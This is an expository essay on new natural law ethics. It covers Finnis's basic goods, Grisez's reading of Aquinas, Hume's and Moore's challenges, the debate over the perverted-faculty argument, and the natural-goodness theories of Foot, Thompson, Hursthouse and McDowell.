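Most people who hear a baby crying in pain see a reason to help without needing a theory of human nature. Since the 1960s, a group of natural-law writers have built an ethics on reasons of this kind. They hold that practical reason grasps certain basic goods directly, without first working out what human beings are. Germain Grisez began the approach in the United States, and the Australian legal philosopher John Finnis gave its best-known statement in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). People often call it "new natural law", although Grisez first presented it as Aquinas's own view.

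### Finnis's seven goods

A *basic good* is something worth pursuing for its own sake that needs no further reason. If a man asks his sister why she is reading about volcanoes, she may say she has an exam. She may also say that she wants to know how they work, and that answer is complete. Finnis thinks there are seven goods of this kind:

- *life*, including health and freedom from the pain that signals injury or illness
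- *knowledge*, wanted for itself and not only for its uses
- *play*, or doing something for the sake of doing it
- *aesthetic experience*
- *sociability*, which runs from bare peace between neighbours to close friendship
- *practical reasonableness*, or using one's own intelligence to decide what to do and what sort of person to be
- *religion*, by which he means being in harmony with whatever the universe ultimately depends on, if there is such a thing

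According to Finnis, the sister feels curious, finds things out, and comes to understand that knowing is worthwhile, for other people as well as for her. She does not infer this from her curiosity. The principle that knowledge is worth pursuing is *self-evident*, meaning that it does not follow from any earlier premise. People still need experience to understand what knowledge is, so they are not born knowing the principle. Finnis also reports that anthropologists have found concern for life, truth and friendship in every society, but he treats this as a reminder of what people can value, not as a proof.

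Lists of basic goods vary by author. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Grisez counted self-integration and justice, that Finnis later added marriage, and that Chappell included pleasure and the avoidance of pain. This disagreement is a problem for a theory of self-evident goods, but it need not refute it, because people can know something in practice and still find it hard to put into words. Leaving out the avoidance of pain is harder to defend. Finnis can explain why someone should treat the infected tooth of a woman with dementia, because her pain is a sign of illness. But a midwife has a reason to relieve labour pain in a healthy birth, even though that pain isn't a sign of illness.

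Finnis denies that the basic goods have any objective order of importance. A person who is drowning will think life matters most, while someone absorbed in a game may feel that the rest of life exists for the sake of play. People can reasonably give one good priority in their own lives, as a scholar does with knowledge, but Finnis thinks this reflects their talents and circumstances rather than a difference in the goods' worth.

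### From goods to moral rules

Finnis adds nine requirements of practical reasonableness to govern how people may pursue the goods, because a list of goods alone does not forbid anything. For example, a robber who kills a shopkeeper to pay his daughter's university fees is pursuing knowledge on her behalf.

| Requirement | An example of what it excludes |
|---|---|
| Have a coherent plan of life | drifting from one craving to the next |
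| Do not arbitrarily discount any basic good | declaring friendship worthless because one has no taste for it |
| Do not arbitrarily prefer some people to others | blocking a neighbour's drive but complaining when he blocks yours |
| Keep some detachment from particular projects | thinking life is meaningless because a business has failed |
| Do not abandon commitments lightly | leaving medical school after one dull week |
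| Be efficient, within the limits set by the other requirements | sending famine relief by a slow route when a faster one costs the same |
| Respect every basic good in every act | killing an innocent person so that kidnappers will free their hostages |
| Foster the common good of one's communities | using the village well but never helping to repair it |
| Follow one's conscience | eating meat while convinced that it is wrong |

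*Does Finnis Get Natural Rights for Everyone* points out that, for Finnis, both the goods and these requirements are pre-moral until someone acts reasonably on them. Morality results when people apply the requirements to their choices, so a morally wrong act is an unreasonable response to the goods.

The seventh requirement supports the strict prohibitions for which natural-law ethics is best known. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, Finnis's argument is roughly this:

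1. To destroy an instance of a basic good for no further purpose is to treat it as worthless, which it is not.
2. To destroy it for the sake of another instance makes sense only if the other is worth more.
3. Distinct instances of basic goods are *incommensurable*, meaning that none is worth more than another, or less, or exactly the same.
4. So it is never reasonable to intend the destruction of an instance of a basic good.

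Finnis compares adding up different goods to adding together the size of a page, the number six and the weight of a book. He says that killing an innocent person to free hostages does nothing in itself except end a life. The hostages' release, if it happens, is a further act that depends on the kidnappers. By contrast, a woman who becomes a historian fails to save the patients she would have treated as a doctor, but this is a side effect of her choice, and she hasn't chosen to harm them.

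The third step seems to support less than Finnis needs. If nobody can compare one life with ten, then nobody can show by comparison whether the killing is the better or the worse choice. Finnis would say that the killer acts directly against a principle of protecting life, whereas someone who refuses to kill does not. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend mostly on a distinction between attacking a good and failing to save it, which a consequentialist will reject.

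In 1983, Grisez instead proposed a single first principle of morality, that people should choose only what is compatible with a will toward "integral human fulfillment", and derived more specific rules from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he assumes from the start that a proper response to the goods must aim at a complete human community. *A Natural-Law Ethics*, a summary of the theory, says the theory aims to ground morality in the goods of real people while keeping absolute rules that protect each person's dignity.

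On Finnis's approach, Ben's lie to Ana about her novel is wrong because it attacks knowledge. Unlike the older account, this explanation doesn't require anyone to work out the natural purpose of speech. However, Finnis holds that lying is always wrong, so he also has to condemn the friend who tells Ana they are going to the dentist when he is driving her to her surprise party. It seems unlikely that half an hour of this false belief seriously damages her share in the good of knowledge.

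### Grisez's reading of Aquinas

Grisez (1965) argued in *The First Principle of Practical Reason* that both admirers and critics of Aquinas had misread I-II 94.2. They took its first principle to be a command, "Do good and avoid evil", which people find in their consciences. On this reading, people then compare a kind of act, such as stealing, with human nature, see that it does not fit, and deduce that they must avoid it.

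Aquinas's principle is that good is to be done *and pursued*. Grisez thinks "pursued" is important because people perform acts but pursue ends. The "good" in the principle therefore refers first to ends such as life and knowledge, not to morally right acts. A surgeon who transplants a stolen kidney acts wrongly, but the life he saves is still a good.

If this is right, even wrongdoers follow the first principle up to a point. For example, someone who embezzles to pay for a holiday wants play and company. Grisez develops Aquinas's comparison between this principle and the law of non-contradiction. People can't think if they disregard that law completely, but they can follow it and still hold false beliefs. Likewise, nobody can act on purpose without aiming at something that seems good, but acting well takes more than this. Grisez also concludes that people grasp the goodness of life or knowledge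 separately and do not derive it from the first principle, just as nobody could deduce botany from the law of non-contradiction. Aquinas's description of the precepts, in the plural, as self-evident supports this conclusion.

Grisez also denies that the first principle is a command. A command combines guidance with the force of somebody's will, but Aquinas holds that people can will only what they already understand to be good. The first principle must therefore come before any act of will.

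This reading rests on a contrast between theoretical and practical reason. Theoretical reason has to match the world, as a surveyor's map has to show where the river is, while practical reason tries to make the world match its plan, as an architect does with a house that doesn't exist yet. Inclinations matter because practical reason learns from them what human beings are able to pursue. The natural law consists of the precepts that reason forms when it understands the objects of those inclinations as ends, not of the inclinations themselves or of human nature.

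In the older dispute between Lehu and Elter, Grisez is closer to Lehu, because he holds that direction comes from reason rather than nature. But he denies that "Follow reason" is the first principle. In his view, acting reasonably is only one of several human goods, and right reason is reason judging by all the principles of natural law. He thinks Kant mistook the value of moral action for the whole of human good.

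Aquinas's text supports Grisez well on how people know the precepts, but less clearly on what makes the goods good. Finnis points to 71.2, where Aquinas says that virtue accords with human nature exactly to the extent that it accords with reason, but the passages about a thing's form that favoured Elter count against Finnis too. Grisez leaves aside the details of how Aquinas orders the inclinations in 94.2, and Finnis calls that order irrelevant to ethics. Finnis's claim is surprising, because Aquinas placed the passage at the centre of his answer.

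### What Hume's passage proves

Grisez's complaint about comparing acts with nature resembles a famous remark by David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume says that writers on morality begin with "is" and "is not" statements about God or human affairs, then suddenly move to "ought" and "ought not". He says that "ought" expresses a new relation, and that these writers should explain how it can be "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it".

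Suppose someone argues that human beings naturally live in society, so they ought not to cheat their neighbours. The conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise, such as that people ought to do whatever living in society requires, and that premise already contains an "ought". Philosophers usually conclude that purely factual premises can't entail a moral conclusion. There are trivial exceptions, since "It is raining" entails "Either it is raining or everyone ought to keep their promises", but they don't help anyone decide what to do.

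Finnis accepts this lesson but thinks Hume was probably attacking a different view, that of the English clergyman Samuel Clarke. Clarke had argued that refusing to do what is fitting is as absurd as denying that two times two is four. Hume replied that merely knowing such a relation would not move anyone to act. Finnis traces Clarke's ideas through the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius to Suárez and probably Vázquez. If Finnis is right, Hume was attacking a view that derived indirectly from the Jesuit theory.

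Hume's logical point doesn't prove that moral claims are false or that reason cannot know them. Conclusions about sheep don't follow from premises that never mention sheep either, but that is no reason to doubt claims about sheep. Hume's point also doesn't prove that goods are independent of facts about human beings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can show at most that a natural-law theorist needs bridge truths connecting human nature with human goods. It doesn't show that no such truths exist.

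### What Moore's open question proves

One way to build the bridge would be to define "good" as "completing human nature". G. E. Moore's argument in *Principia Ethica* (1903) is an attempt to rule out every definition of this kind. Using pleasure as the example, it goes like this:

1. Suppose that "good" simply means "pleasant".
2. Then asking whether something pleasant is good would be the same as asking whether something pleasant is pleasant.
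3. But the first question is open. Someone who understands both words can still wonder about the answer.
4. So "good" does not mean "pleasant".

Moore thought any other proposed definition would fail the same test. He concluded that goodness is a simple property that nobody can define, and he used the term "naturalistic fallacy" for the mistake of identifying it with some other property.

Moore's open-question test seems to work against defining goodness as the completion of human nature. A person can understand that raising children completes something in human nature and still ask whether it is good. The two expressions therefore probably differ in meaning, but they could still pick out the same thing. People once wondered whether water was H₂O, and it was. Goodness and the completion of a nature might also be one property that people describe in two ways. Correct definitions can also be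 surprising, so a question that feels open does not always show that a definition is wrong. Philippa Foot goes further and rejects Moore's assumption that "good" names a property one can consider apart from the kind of thing that has it.

Moore himself believed that whether something is good in itself depends on what it is like, so his argument is compatible with the claim that human goods depend on human nature.

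Grisez does not rely on Moore, and he thinks Moore made a subtle mistake. People who say that good is to be pursued are giving direction, like someone who says that the milk is to go in the fridge. They are not reporting that goodness has an extra property called obligatoriness.

### Grisez's attack on the textbooks

Grisez (1983), in *Christian Moral Principles*, calls the textbook view "scholastic natural-law theory" and says that Suárez developed it. He admits that it has advantages, since it makes moral judgement a matter of truth rather than feeling and lets people criticize the customs of their own society. He also grants that nature sets some standards. For example, certain rules of diet follow from the fact that the stomach is for digesting.

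Grisez's main objection is that comparing an act with human nature gives only a fact. A moralist who finds that theft doesn't match human nature has learned something about theft, but not yet that people ought not to steal. The textbook writers filled this gap with God's command, which they took from Suárez. Grisez replies that "God forbids theft" is another fact, and that it tells people how to act only if they already accept that they should obey God. He had made the same point about threats in 1965. "God will punish thieves" gives someone a reason not to steal only if he also accepts that he should avoid terrible consequences.

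Suárez could answer that people already know they should obey God. Grisez himself lists "God should be obeyed before all" among the precepts that are self-evident in themselves, though not to everyone. With that precept the argument from command is valid, but the "ought" then comes from the precept and not from the command, which is what Grisez wanted to show. Grisez's later outline in *Natural Law, God, Religion, and Human Fulfillment* (2001) reverses the textbook order by starting from the principles of practical reason and explaining how they manifest God.

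Grisez's other objection in *Christian Moral Principles* concerns freedom. Monkeys do well by doing what comes naturally, but human beings partly make themselves by their choices, so their standard has to be the fulfilment open to them and not a pattern they already have. For example, a young man deciding whether to become a potter or a nurse will learn little by comparing each career with human nature, since both fit. In the next question of the same chapter, *Some Mistaken Theories of Moral Principles*, Grisez says this explains why the older moral theology was better at prohibiting things than at helping people to flourish. An act that conflicts with nature can be forbidden absolutely, but nobody can perform every act that agrees with it.

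The objection about "ought" does not refute every textbook. A writer can start with "The human good is to be sought," add that knowledge is part of the human good, and validly conclude that knowledge is to be sought, because the first premise is already practical. Grisez concedes in 1965 that these premises escape his criticism, but he rejects the derivation for a different reason. He thinks that if the "good" in the first principle meant one definite thing, every other good would count only as a means to it, and people could no longer choose freely between ways of life. This reason is weaker, because the human good could be a whole with several parts, as health includes both a sound heart and sound lungs.

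### Veatch, McInerny and Brock

Henry Veatch, an American Aristotelian, replied to Finnis and Grisez in 1981 that they had accepted a modern picture of facts that Aquinas did not share. No "ought" could come from nature if it consisted only of inert facts, but for an Aristotelian, a thing's nature includes tendencies toward completion, so what it is already includes what it is directed toward. For example, nobody can say what a child is without mentioning what she has the potential to become.

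Grisez had partly anticipated this. He agrees that tendencies are real features of things. In his example, a spoonful of sugar held over hot coffee is soluble even though it hasn't dissolved. He also agrees that one can conclude from facts about the season that the roses ought to be blooming soon. But he thinks this kind of "ought" does not explain moral judgement, because a rose that fails to bloom has done nothing wrong, and the gardener needs some further reason to care about it.

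Veatch could say that a human being is both the rose and the gardener. The tendency toward completion is her own, so it would be odd for her to ask why it should matter to her. It is therefore very plausible that she should pursue what completes her, but this is a practical principle that she has to accept in addition to the description of her nature. Finnis replied to Veatch that he had never denied that goods depend on human nature, and had denied only that people first learn about those goods by deducing them from it.

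Ralph McInerny thought that Grisez and Finnis had separated practical reason too sharply from knowledge of the world. He appealed to Aquinas's view that knowledge can be more or less practical. A builder may think about how to build a house without planning to build it, and the same knowledge becomes fully practical when he decides to start. McInerny also objected that Aquinas orders the human goods under a last end, while Finnis puts them all on one level. Finnis and Grisez replied that they did not consider knowledge of the world irrelevant. The builder example supports McInerny less than it may seem, because the builder starts work when he comes to want a house, and knowing how houses stand up did not give him that aim.

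Russell Hittinger made a broader complaint in a 1987 book. According to Grisez's *Some Critical Notes on Russell Hittinger’s Book*, Hittinger thinks the theory fails because it leaves out metaphysics and the philosophical study of human beings.

People who derive the goods from nature must explain how everyone can know the basic precepts, as Aquinas says they do, when very few people have studied metaphysics. Stephen Brock, in a 2020 book on Aquinas, agrees with Veatch that nature includes direction toward ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defends the derivation in a way meant to take account of this difficulty. Such a defence is easier if knowing human nature does not require a theory. A ten-year-old knows that people fall ill, get lonely and want explanations. This is knowledge of human nature, though she would not call it that, and she may well use it when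 deciding to visit a friend who has broken his leg.

### Whether goods depend on nature or people learn them by studying it

Separating two claims makes much of this dispute easier to follow. The first is that certain things are good for human beings *because* of human nature. The second is that people learn what is good *by studying* that nature. The first claim can be true without the second. For example, a toddler on a hot day knows that a drink would be good, even though she knows nothing about kidneys, which are part of the reason it is good.

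Finnis accepts the first claim, agreeing with a critic who wrote that "were man's nature different, so would be his duties". If nobody could die or be injured, for instance, a rule against killing would be pointless. He rejects the second claim, at least as an account of how people come to know the first principles. The textbook writers accepted both claims, while a Platonist rejects the first.

Knowledge of the basic goods cannot be completely separated from knowledge of human nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that if human nature explains why knowledge is good, then someone who understood the explanation could, in principle, reason from human nature to the good. It would be strange for an explanation to exist that nobody could ever learn from.

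People who rely on inclinations also face a version of the problem about which feelings count. Many people want power and prestige at least as much as they want beauty, but neither is on Finnis's list. He says that some urges do not correspond to any basic good. A desire for cruelty needs explaining in a way that curiosity does not, as would a desire for a plate of mud for no reason. This seems right about cruelty, but nobody is baffled by a man who wants to be famous, so being easy to understand cannot be what separates basic goods from the other things people want.

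Mark Murphy tries to join the two approaches in *Natural Law and Practical Rationality* (2001). He thinks an observer who judges that friendship is part of human flourishing and someone deciding how to live who judges that friendship is worth pursuing are judging the same fact. Each judgement can therefore correct the other. Someone who only observed human beings could list thousands of things they can do, including holding grudges, without knowing which of them make a life go well. Having a friend and seeing why friendship is worthwhile helps to supply that knowledge. Someone who wants fame, meanwhile, might learn from studying people that they value it mostly as a sign of achievement, and might then worry less about fame and more about the achievement.

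The two kinds of judgement in Murphy's method can support each other even if neither is completely reliable, which answers the objection that the method is circular. The more serious danger is that the same assumptions have shaped both. In a society that admires conquest, an observer may describe conquest as human flourishing, and a young man brought up there may find it obviously worth pursuing.

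### The perverted-faculty argument

Catholic moralists long used an argument against contraception that shows what is at stake between the two approaches. It is called the perverted-faculty argument because it condemns turning a natural power against its purpose:

1. The natural end of the sexual faculty is to start new life.
2. People who use contraception exercise this faculty while preventing it from reaching its end.
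3. It is always wrong to exercise a natural faculty while preventing it from reaching its end.
4. So contraception is always wrong.

In *Christian Moral Principles*, Grisez says the argument begs the question, and he attacks the third premise with two examples. Nobody objects to earplugs, which stop the ears from hearing, or to sugarless gum, which gives the pleasure of chewing without nutrition. If these are harmless, a married couple may ask why they should not have sex to celebrate their marriage while excluding a purpose they have good reason not to pursue at the moment.

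Edward Feser, an American philosopher who defended the argument in 2015, replies that Grisez fails to distinguish three things. A person may *not use* a faculty, may use it for something *other than* its end, or may use it in a way *contrary to* its end. Only the last is wrong. A man who sleeps with earplugs in is not using his hearing. A woman chewing gum is using her jaw for something other than eating, but she isn't stopping any food from nourishing her. The distinction also answers the example of walking on one's hands, which uses them for something other than their end but not in a way contrary to it.

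Feser's distinction deals with Grisez's two examples, but others are harder for him. Some overweight people take a drug with their meals that stops the body from absorbing part of the fat. They use their digestion and, in the same meal, deliberately prevent it from doing some of its work. This looks like using a faculty contrary to its end, yet hardly anybody thinks it is immoral. Feser could say that digestion exists for the sake of health, so a drug that improves health does not frustrate it. But then the standard is the good of the whole person, not the end of one faculty, and a woman whose heart condition makes pregnancy dangerous can give the same reason for taking the contraceptive pill.

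The third premise also needs support. Feser argues for it from the Aristotelian view that a thing's good is whatever fulfils its natural ends, so acting against such an end can never be good for the agent. This is Veatch's position applied to a single organ. It is much easier to accept for a whole human life than for each of its parts, because people regularly sacrifice the work of one part for the rest. For example, most people admire a living donor who gives up a healthy kidney to save her brother.

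Grisez accepted the Catholic prohibition of contraception but defended it by appeal to the good of life. On his view, a couple who use contraception choose to keep a possible new life from beginning, and so choose against a basic good. This argument avoids any claim about what organs are for, but it raises a different problem, because a couple who have sex only on infertile days also want to avoid having a child. Grisez has to say that this couple merely refrain from causing a new life, while the first couple act against one. A critic could object that no child exists in either case, so it is hard to see whose life the first couple have acted against.

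## Human goodness judged as we judge other living things

Grisez doubted that facts about roses could explain moral judgement, since a rose that fails to bloom has done nothing wrong. The English philosopher Philippa Foot (1920–2010) thought plants were a good place to start. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she argues that a person who breaks promises is defective in much the same sense as a rose that can't bloom, though the person's defect is in the will. Foot was an atheist, so her theory shows how much of natural-law ethics can be kept without a divine lawgiver.

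### What "the wolf hunts in packs" means

Foot took her starting point from Michael Thompson, her graduate student in Los Angeles, who had developed a remark of Anscombe's about teeth. As Foot explains to Voorhoeve (2009) in *The Grammar of Goodness*, we say that human beings have 32 teeth even though very few do. The sentence can't mean that everyone has 32 teeth, or that most people do, and it means more than that some people do. Similarly, "The wolf hunts in packs" is still true when an old wolf lives alone and eats mice.

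Thompson explains this with an invented jellyfish in *Apprehending Human Form*, a lecture published in 2004. An expert finds a jellyfish on a distant reef. Its tentacles are so short and its body so thin that she takes it for a deformed cross jelly, a familiar species. Then she discovers that the reef is full of them, and so is another reef many miles away. She decides that this is a new species, names it the umbrella jelly and begins a monograph. She writes that the umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles and lays hundreds of eggs, and that the egg develops into a polyp and then into an adult.

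Thompson calls these statements *natural-historical judgments*. Their subject is a *life-form*, his term for the kind of living thing an individual belongs to. They can't be statistics, because almost all the eggs die. If even a fair proportion developed as the monograph describes, jellyfish would soon fill the sea.

In *The Representation of Life* (1995), Thompson also denies that such statements contain an unstated "other things being equal". A bobcat kitten dies if its mother leaves it and grows up if she nurses it. To say which of these happens when nothing interferes, we already have to know that bobcat mothers nurse their young. He adds that natural-historical judgments can be combined in a way that statistics can't. If the umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles, and the umbrella jelly lays hundreds of eggs, it follows that the umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles and lays hundreds of eggs, even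 if this has never been true of any individual jelly. But if most passengers on a bus are under thirty and most have luggage, it doesn't follow that most are under thirty and have luggage.

Judgments of defect follow by a simple rule:

- The S is F.
- This S is not F.
- So this S is defective in that it is not F.

An umbrella jelly with 143 tentacles is therefore defective, no matter how many others have also lost one. Whether an animal is defective depends on its kind. The expert's first specimen would have been badly deformed if it were a cross jelly, but it was sound as an umbrella jelly.

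A follower of Hume will ask how a description of living things can yield a standard for judging them. Thompson answers that nobody can describe what is going on in a living thing without some idea of its life-form, so the description already includes the standard. An amoeba reproduces by dividing, but when a human cell divides in much the same way, the person is only growing or healing. We can't tell these processes apart without knowing how amoebas and human beings live. Thompson therefore thinks that what ought to be true of an individual is what is true of its life-form. This seems right about tentacles, but it doesn't yet show that a creature able to think about its own life-form has any reason to live up to it.

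### Foot's argument from roots to promises

Foot follows Peter Geach, who thought that "good" works like "big", in that we have to know what kind of thing we are judging before we can apply it. A big mouse is not a big animal, and a good paperweight may be a bad hammer. Moore had instead treated "good" as the name of a property, much like "yellow". If Geach is right, Moore's question whether something is good may have no clear meaning until someone specifies a kind. We can find out whether an oak's deep, sturdy roots are good roots by learning how oaks live.

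Foot also used the example of plants to argue against the view that to call something good is to recommend or choose it. Land, in *Natural Goodness in Philippa Foot*, explains that on this view "good roots" would have to mean roots one should choose if one were an oak, which Foot thought was absurd.

Geach's point is not enough by itself to give anyone a reason to act. Good burglars are quiet, but nobody has a reason to be quiet merely because good burglars are. Foot can reply that a burglar can give up burglary, while nobody can give up being human. The rest of her argument runs as follows:

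1. Every species has a characteristic way of developing, keeping itself alive and reproducing.
2. It does these things by particular means. Owls find food by seeing in the dark, and wolves hunt together.
3. These means set norms for the members of the species. An owl should see in the dark, and a wolf should join the hunt.
4. An individual that falls short is defective in that respect. Foot's example is a free-riding wolf that eats with the pack but takes no part in the hunt.
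5. Human beings also have a characteristic way of life, and they need certain things to live well in it.
6. Some of the things they need are qualities of the will, such as being true to one's word.
7. So a person who lacks these qualities has a natural defect, and this is what moral badness is.

In the third step, Foot narrows Thompson's rule by counting only features that do something for the animal. A peacock needs its bright tail to get a mate, so a dull tail is a defect. As far as she knows, the little patch of blue on a blue tit's tail has no such role, so a blue tit without it would be odd but not defective. The norms also depend on how the species normally lives. A predator that has lost its fierceness is defective even if it does well in a zoo.

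The comparison with plants and animals becomes strained at the fifth step. An oak does well if it grows, survives and reproduces, but Foot doesn't think this is enough for people, or that a woman chooses badly by deciding not to have children. Human beings also need friendship and the ability to learn a language, follow stories and laugh at jokes. The list is convincing, but drawing it up requires judging what makes a human life good. Millum (2006) concludes that judgments about natural and moral goodness are of different types. Foot would say that the human good is different, but that people reason from it to the needs and defects of individuals in the same way as they do for plants and animals.

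Promising shows how the sixth step works, in an explanation Foot borrows from Anscombe. People often need others to do things for them later and out of their sight, and usually can't force them to. A woman who is dying of cancer may need her brother to bring up her children, and he can only promise her that he will. Anscombe calls something an *Aristotelian necessity* if people can't obtain some good without it. Human beings need promises, and therefore people who keep them, much as wolves need other wolves that hunt.

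A utilitarian could agree with this and still break a promise when nobody would suffer. Foot therefore picks a harder case from the memoirs of the Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin. A local man in the Malay archipelago had agreed to work for an anthropologist on condition that the anthropologist never photographed him. One day, while the man was asleep, the anthropologist badly wanted to take his picture. The man would never have found out, but the anthropologist remembered their agreement and didn't take it.

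Foot thinks he was right. A critic can object that human beings need only the general practice of promising, which one secret photograph wouldn't destroy. But the man had asked for a promise because he couldn't protect himself while he slept. Somebody who keeps his word only when he might get caught can't give the man what he wanted, or give the dying woman what she wants from her brother. Foot's argument can explain why the promise still counted when it could have been broken without anyone finding out. It doesn't make promises absolute, and she didn't think they were. The brother may miss a promised visit if a neighbour needs driving to hospital.

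R. M. Hare, whose account of "good" Foot was attacking, denied that anyone could deduce an obligation from the fact that someone has promised. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 4.4.3, "The Good Promise-Keeper"* reports his objection that "promise" has a meaning only within an institution, and that people who use the word to say what someone must do already accept the institution's rule. Foot can partly answer this, because she argues for the rule from what human beings need. But her answer assumes that a person has reason to be the way human life requires people to be.

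### Hursthouse's four ends

Rosalind Hursthouse, a New Zealand philosopher influenced by Foot, develops the comparison with animals in more detail in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). We evaluate only a plant's parts and operations, such as its leaves and the way it takes up water, and ask whether they help it survive and continue its species. With animals, we also evaluate actions and, in the more complex ones, emotions and desires. These complex animals can feel pain and enjoyment, so we take those into account too. If animals live in groups, we also ask whether they help the group function well.

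Hursthouse therefore evaluates a social animal's parts, operations, actions, and emotions and desires by how well they serve four ends in the way characteristic of its species. The examples in the table illustrate her scheme.

| End | In a wolf | In a human being |
|---|---|---|
| The individual's survival | running from a forest fire | enough courage to have a lump examined |
| Continuing the species | feeding the pups | affection for one's children |
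| Characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain | playing with other wolves | taking pleasure in a friend's company |
| The good functioning of the group | joining the hunt | honesty about money |

In Hursthouse's account, emotion is one of the things we judge in a person, as well as an influence on how well that person reasons. A father who looks after his son perfectly but feels nothing for him shows how this differs from Kant's view, since Kant valued affection mainly as a means. For Hursthouse, affection for children helps human beings to raise them, but it is also a characteristic human pleasure, so a father who never enjoys his child is missing something even if the child lacks nothing.

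The four ends also help decide which feelings count. They give us a reason to criticize envy, which spoils friendships, but it is still hard to criticize the raiding clan that is merciless only to outsiders. The clan may function very well as a group, and nobody thinks wolves are defective for attacking a neighbouring pack. To condemn the raiders, Hursthouse has to appeal to what they could understand about the people they rob. Unlike wolves, the raiders know that outsiders have children and fear death, and they could treat this as a reason to stop.

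Hursthouse doesn't add a fifth end for reason, but reason changes the scheme considerably. Other animals have a fairly fixed way of life, so it makes no sense to criticize a cuckoo for not raising its own chicks. Human beings live in many different ways, in places as varied as fishing villages, monasteries and tower blocks. Hursthouse thinks their characteristic way of life is to do what they can rightly see they have reason to do. So she can't condemn a nun merely for not having children, and a man can't excuse neglecting his baby by showing that most male mammals do the same. Moral evaluation also leaves out much of what we evaluate in a wolf, such as eyesight, since short sight in a person isn't a defect of character.

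### McDowell's rational wolf

If human beings can question how they pursue these ends, they can presumably question the ends as well. John McDowell, Thompson's colleague at Pittsburgh, had raised this difficulty in "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995), an essay for a volume in Foot's honour. He imagines that some wolves acquire reason. One of them knows that wolves need to hunt together, but it can now consider alternatives to what comes naturally. It notices that it could hang back while the others bring down the prey and still take its share of the meat, and it asks why it should help with the hunt.

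Repeating that wolves need to cooperate won't give this wolf a reason to do so. McDowell points out that nothing follows about what this particular wolf needs, just as nobody can work out how many teeth he has from the fact that human beings have 32. Thompson himself makes this observation about natural-historical judgments. Thompson's rule does imply that the wolf will be defective if it shirks. But a man with 31 teeth is also imperfect in one respect, as Foot accepts, and if he can chew well he has no reason to have the defect treated. The wolf may likewise see no reason to correct its own defect. Before it could reason, its nature simply led it to hunt. Now it has to think about what wolves need, and it may decide that those needs don't matter much.

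McDowell doesn't conclude that the wolf should shirk. He thinks people learn to recognize reasons through their upbringing, which gives them a *second nature*. A girl whose parents taught her to be fair notices that her brother has done all the washing-up and sees this as a reason to help. She can later question any of her values, but only by relying on her other values. According to Thompson, McDowell thinks ethics doesn't need an external grounding and can't have one.

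In the 1970s Foot held that a person could recognize a moral rule and have no reason to follow it, as with a rule of etiquette, so she would have had some sympathy with the wolf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* notes that she later changed her mind about moral reasons. Levy (2009) quotes her mature view, on which keeping one's word or helping a neighbor is as much a part of practical rationality as protecting one's own life. If the wolf agrees that reason requires it to hunt with the others and still asks why it should, Foot's answer is that no further reason can be given.

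This is a good reply to a wolf that thinks only about meat. Such a wolf assumes that a free meal gives it a reason to act, and asks for proof only that the pack's needs do. But it can question its hunger too. If the needs of wolves give it no reason to act, its own appetite may not either. *Philippa Foot a snapshot*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, explains Foot's similar view that a rational person has to give more weight to what sustains human life than to what is merely pleasant. A man who ruins his lungs for a trivial pleasure is foolish even if he says he doesn't care about his future, so desire can't be the only source of reasons.

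Foot still has to show that fairness is among the things good reasoning takes into account. She says that the human life-form determines this, just as it determines what counts as good human eyesight. Levy argues that natural goodness is not an adequate foundation for practical rationality. Foot's argument does seem circular, because we are supposed to use facts about human life to determine which reasoning is sound, but we need sound reasoning to decide which of those facts matter.

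Thompson largely accepts the circle. He denies that a single wolf could have reason, just as a person who had never learned to calculate could not suddenly do long division. We would have to imagine a whole species of rational wolves, and what counted as good reasoning for them might be unlike anything we recognize. He says that treating justice as a reason is part of how human beings live, and that this helps make justice a reason for them. We don't first study people and then discover that justice gives them reasons. He compares this to Kant's "fact of reason", an awareness of the moral law that nobody can derive from anything more basic. Thompson thinks our confidence in justice has to be "groundless" at a certain level.

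This makes Foot's position more consistent but reduces what it can prove. Callicles, who argues in Plato's *Gorgias* that justice is only a convention, could accept everything Thompson says about life-forms and still claim that the just person is the stunted specimen, like a bonsai. Thompson grants that the general theory can't refute Callicles, and that people have to argue with him about human life itself.

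Hursthouse concedes more to the wolf from the start. She never says that anyone is obliged to pursue the four ends, and she doesn't expect them to persuade a wicked person. They are for someone who already has an ethical outlook and wants to test it. A woman who grew up believing that wives should never complain may find that keeping silent makes her ill, spoils her marriage and teaches her sons to expect obedience. She then has good reason to doubt that her silence was a virtue, and she needn't have stepped outside all her values to reach that doubt.

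These answers show that the selfish wolf has no special standing to demand reasons, and Hursthouse's also shows that facts about human needs can correct an upbringing. But they don't restore the automatic authority nature had over the wolf before it could think. The dying woman's need for a reliable brother is an excellent reason for him to keep his word, but he has to recognize it as one. Someone who sincerely doesn't will not change his mind on hearing that he is a defective human being. On this point Foot and Hursthouse are closer to McDowell than one might expect.

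### Aquinas and the secular naturalists

Foot owed a good deal to Aquinas, whom Anscombe had advised her to read. Gorevan (2008) describes how useful Foot found his treatment of particular virtues and vices in defending objectivity in ethics. She told Voorhoeve that she was amazed that Aquinas called talkativeness a vice, but saw that there would have to be a reason for it. A student suggested that someone who is always talking has no time to think. When a young man said after a lecture that perhaps his girlfriend didn't need to think, Foot replied, "Everybody needs to think!" In her later theory, she tries to explain what kind of claim this is.

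The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Foot and Thompson in the natural-law tradition, although they reject the first of the seven features it lists for theories like Aquinas's, namely that God gives the natural law. In *From Ethical Naturalism to Aquinas’ Notion of Natural Law*, Asla and Paladino (2024) find a partial convergence between Aquinas and a "humble" naturalism, which gives biology and psychology a significant role in ethics without reducing ethics to them. They argue that, for Aquinas, natural inclinations are necessary for morality but not sufficient, since reason must give them a place in a well-ordered life. Sexual attraction, for example, takes a different form in creatures who can make promises to one another.

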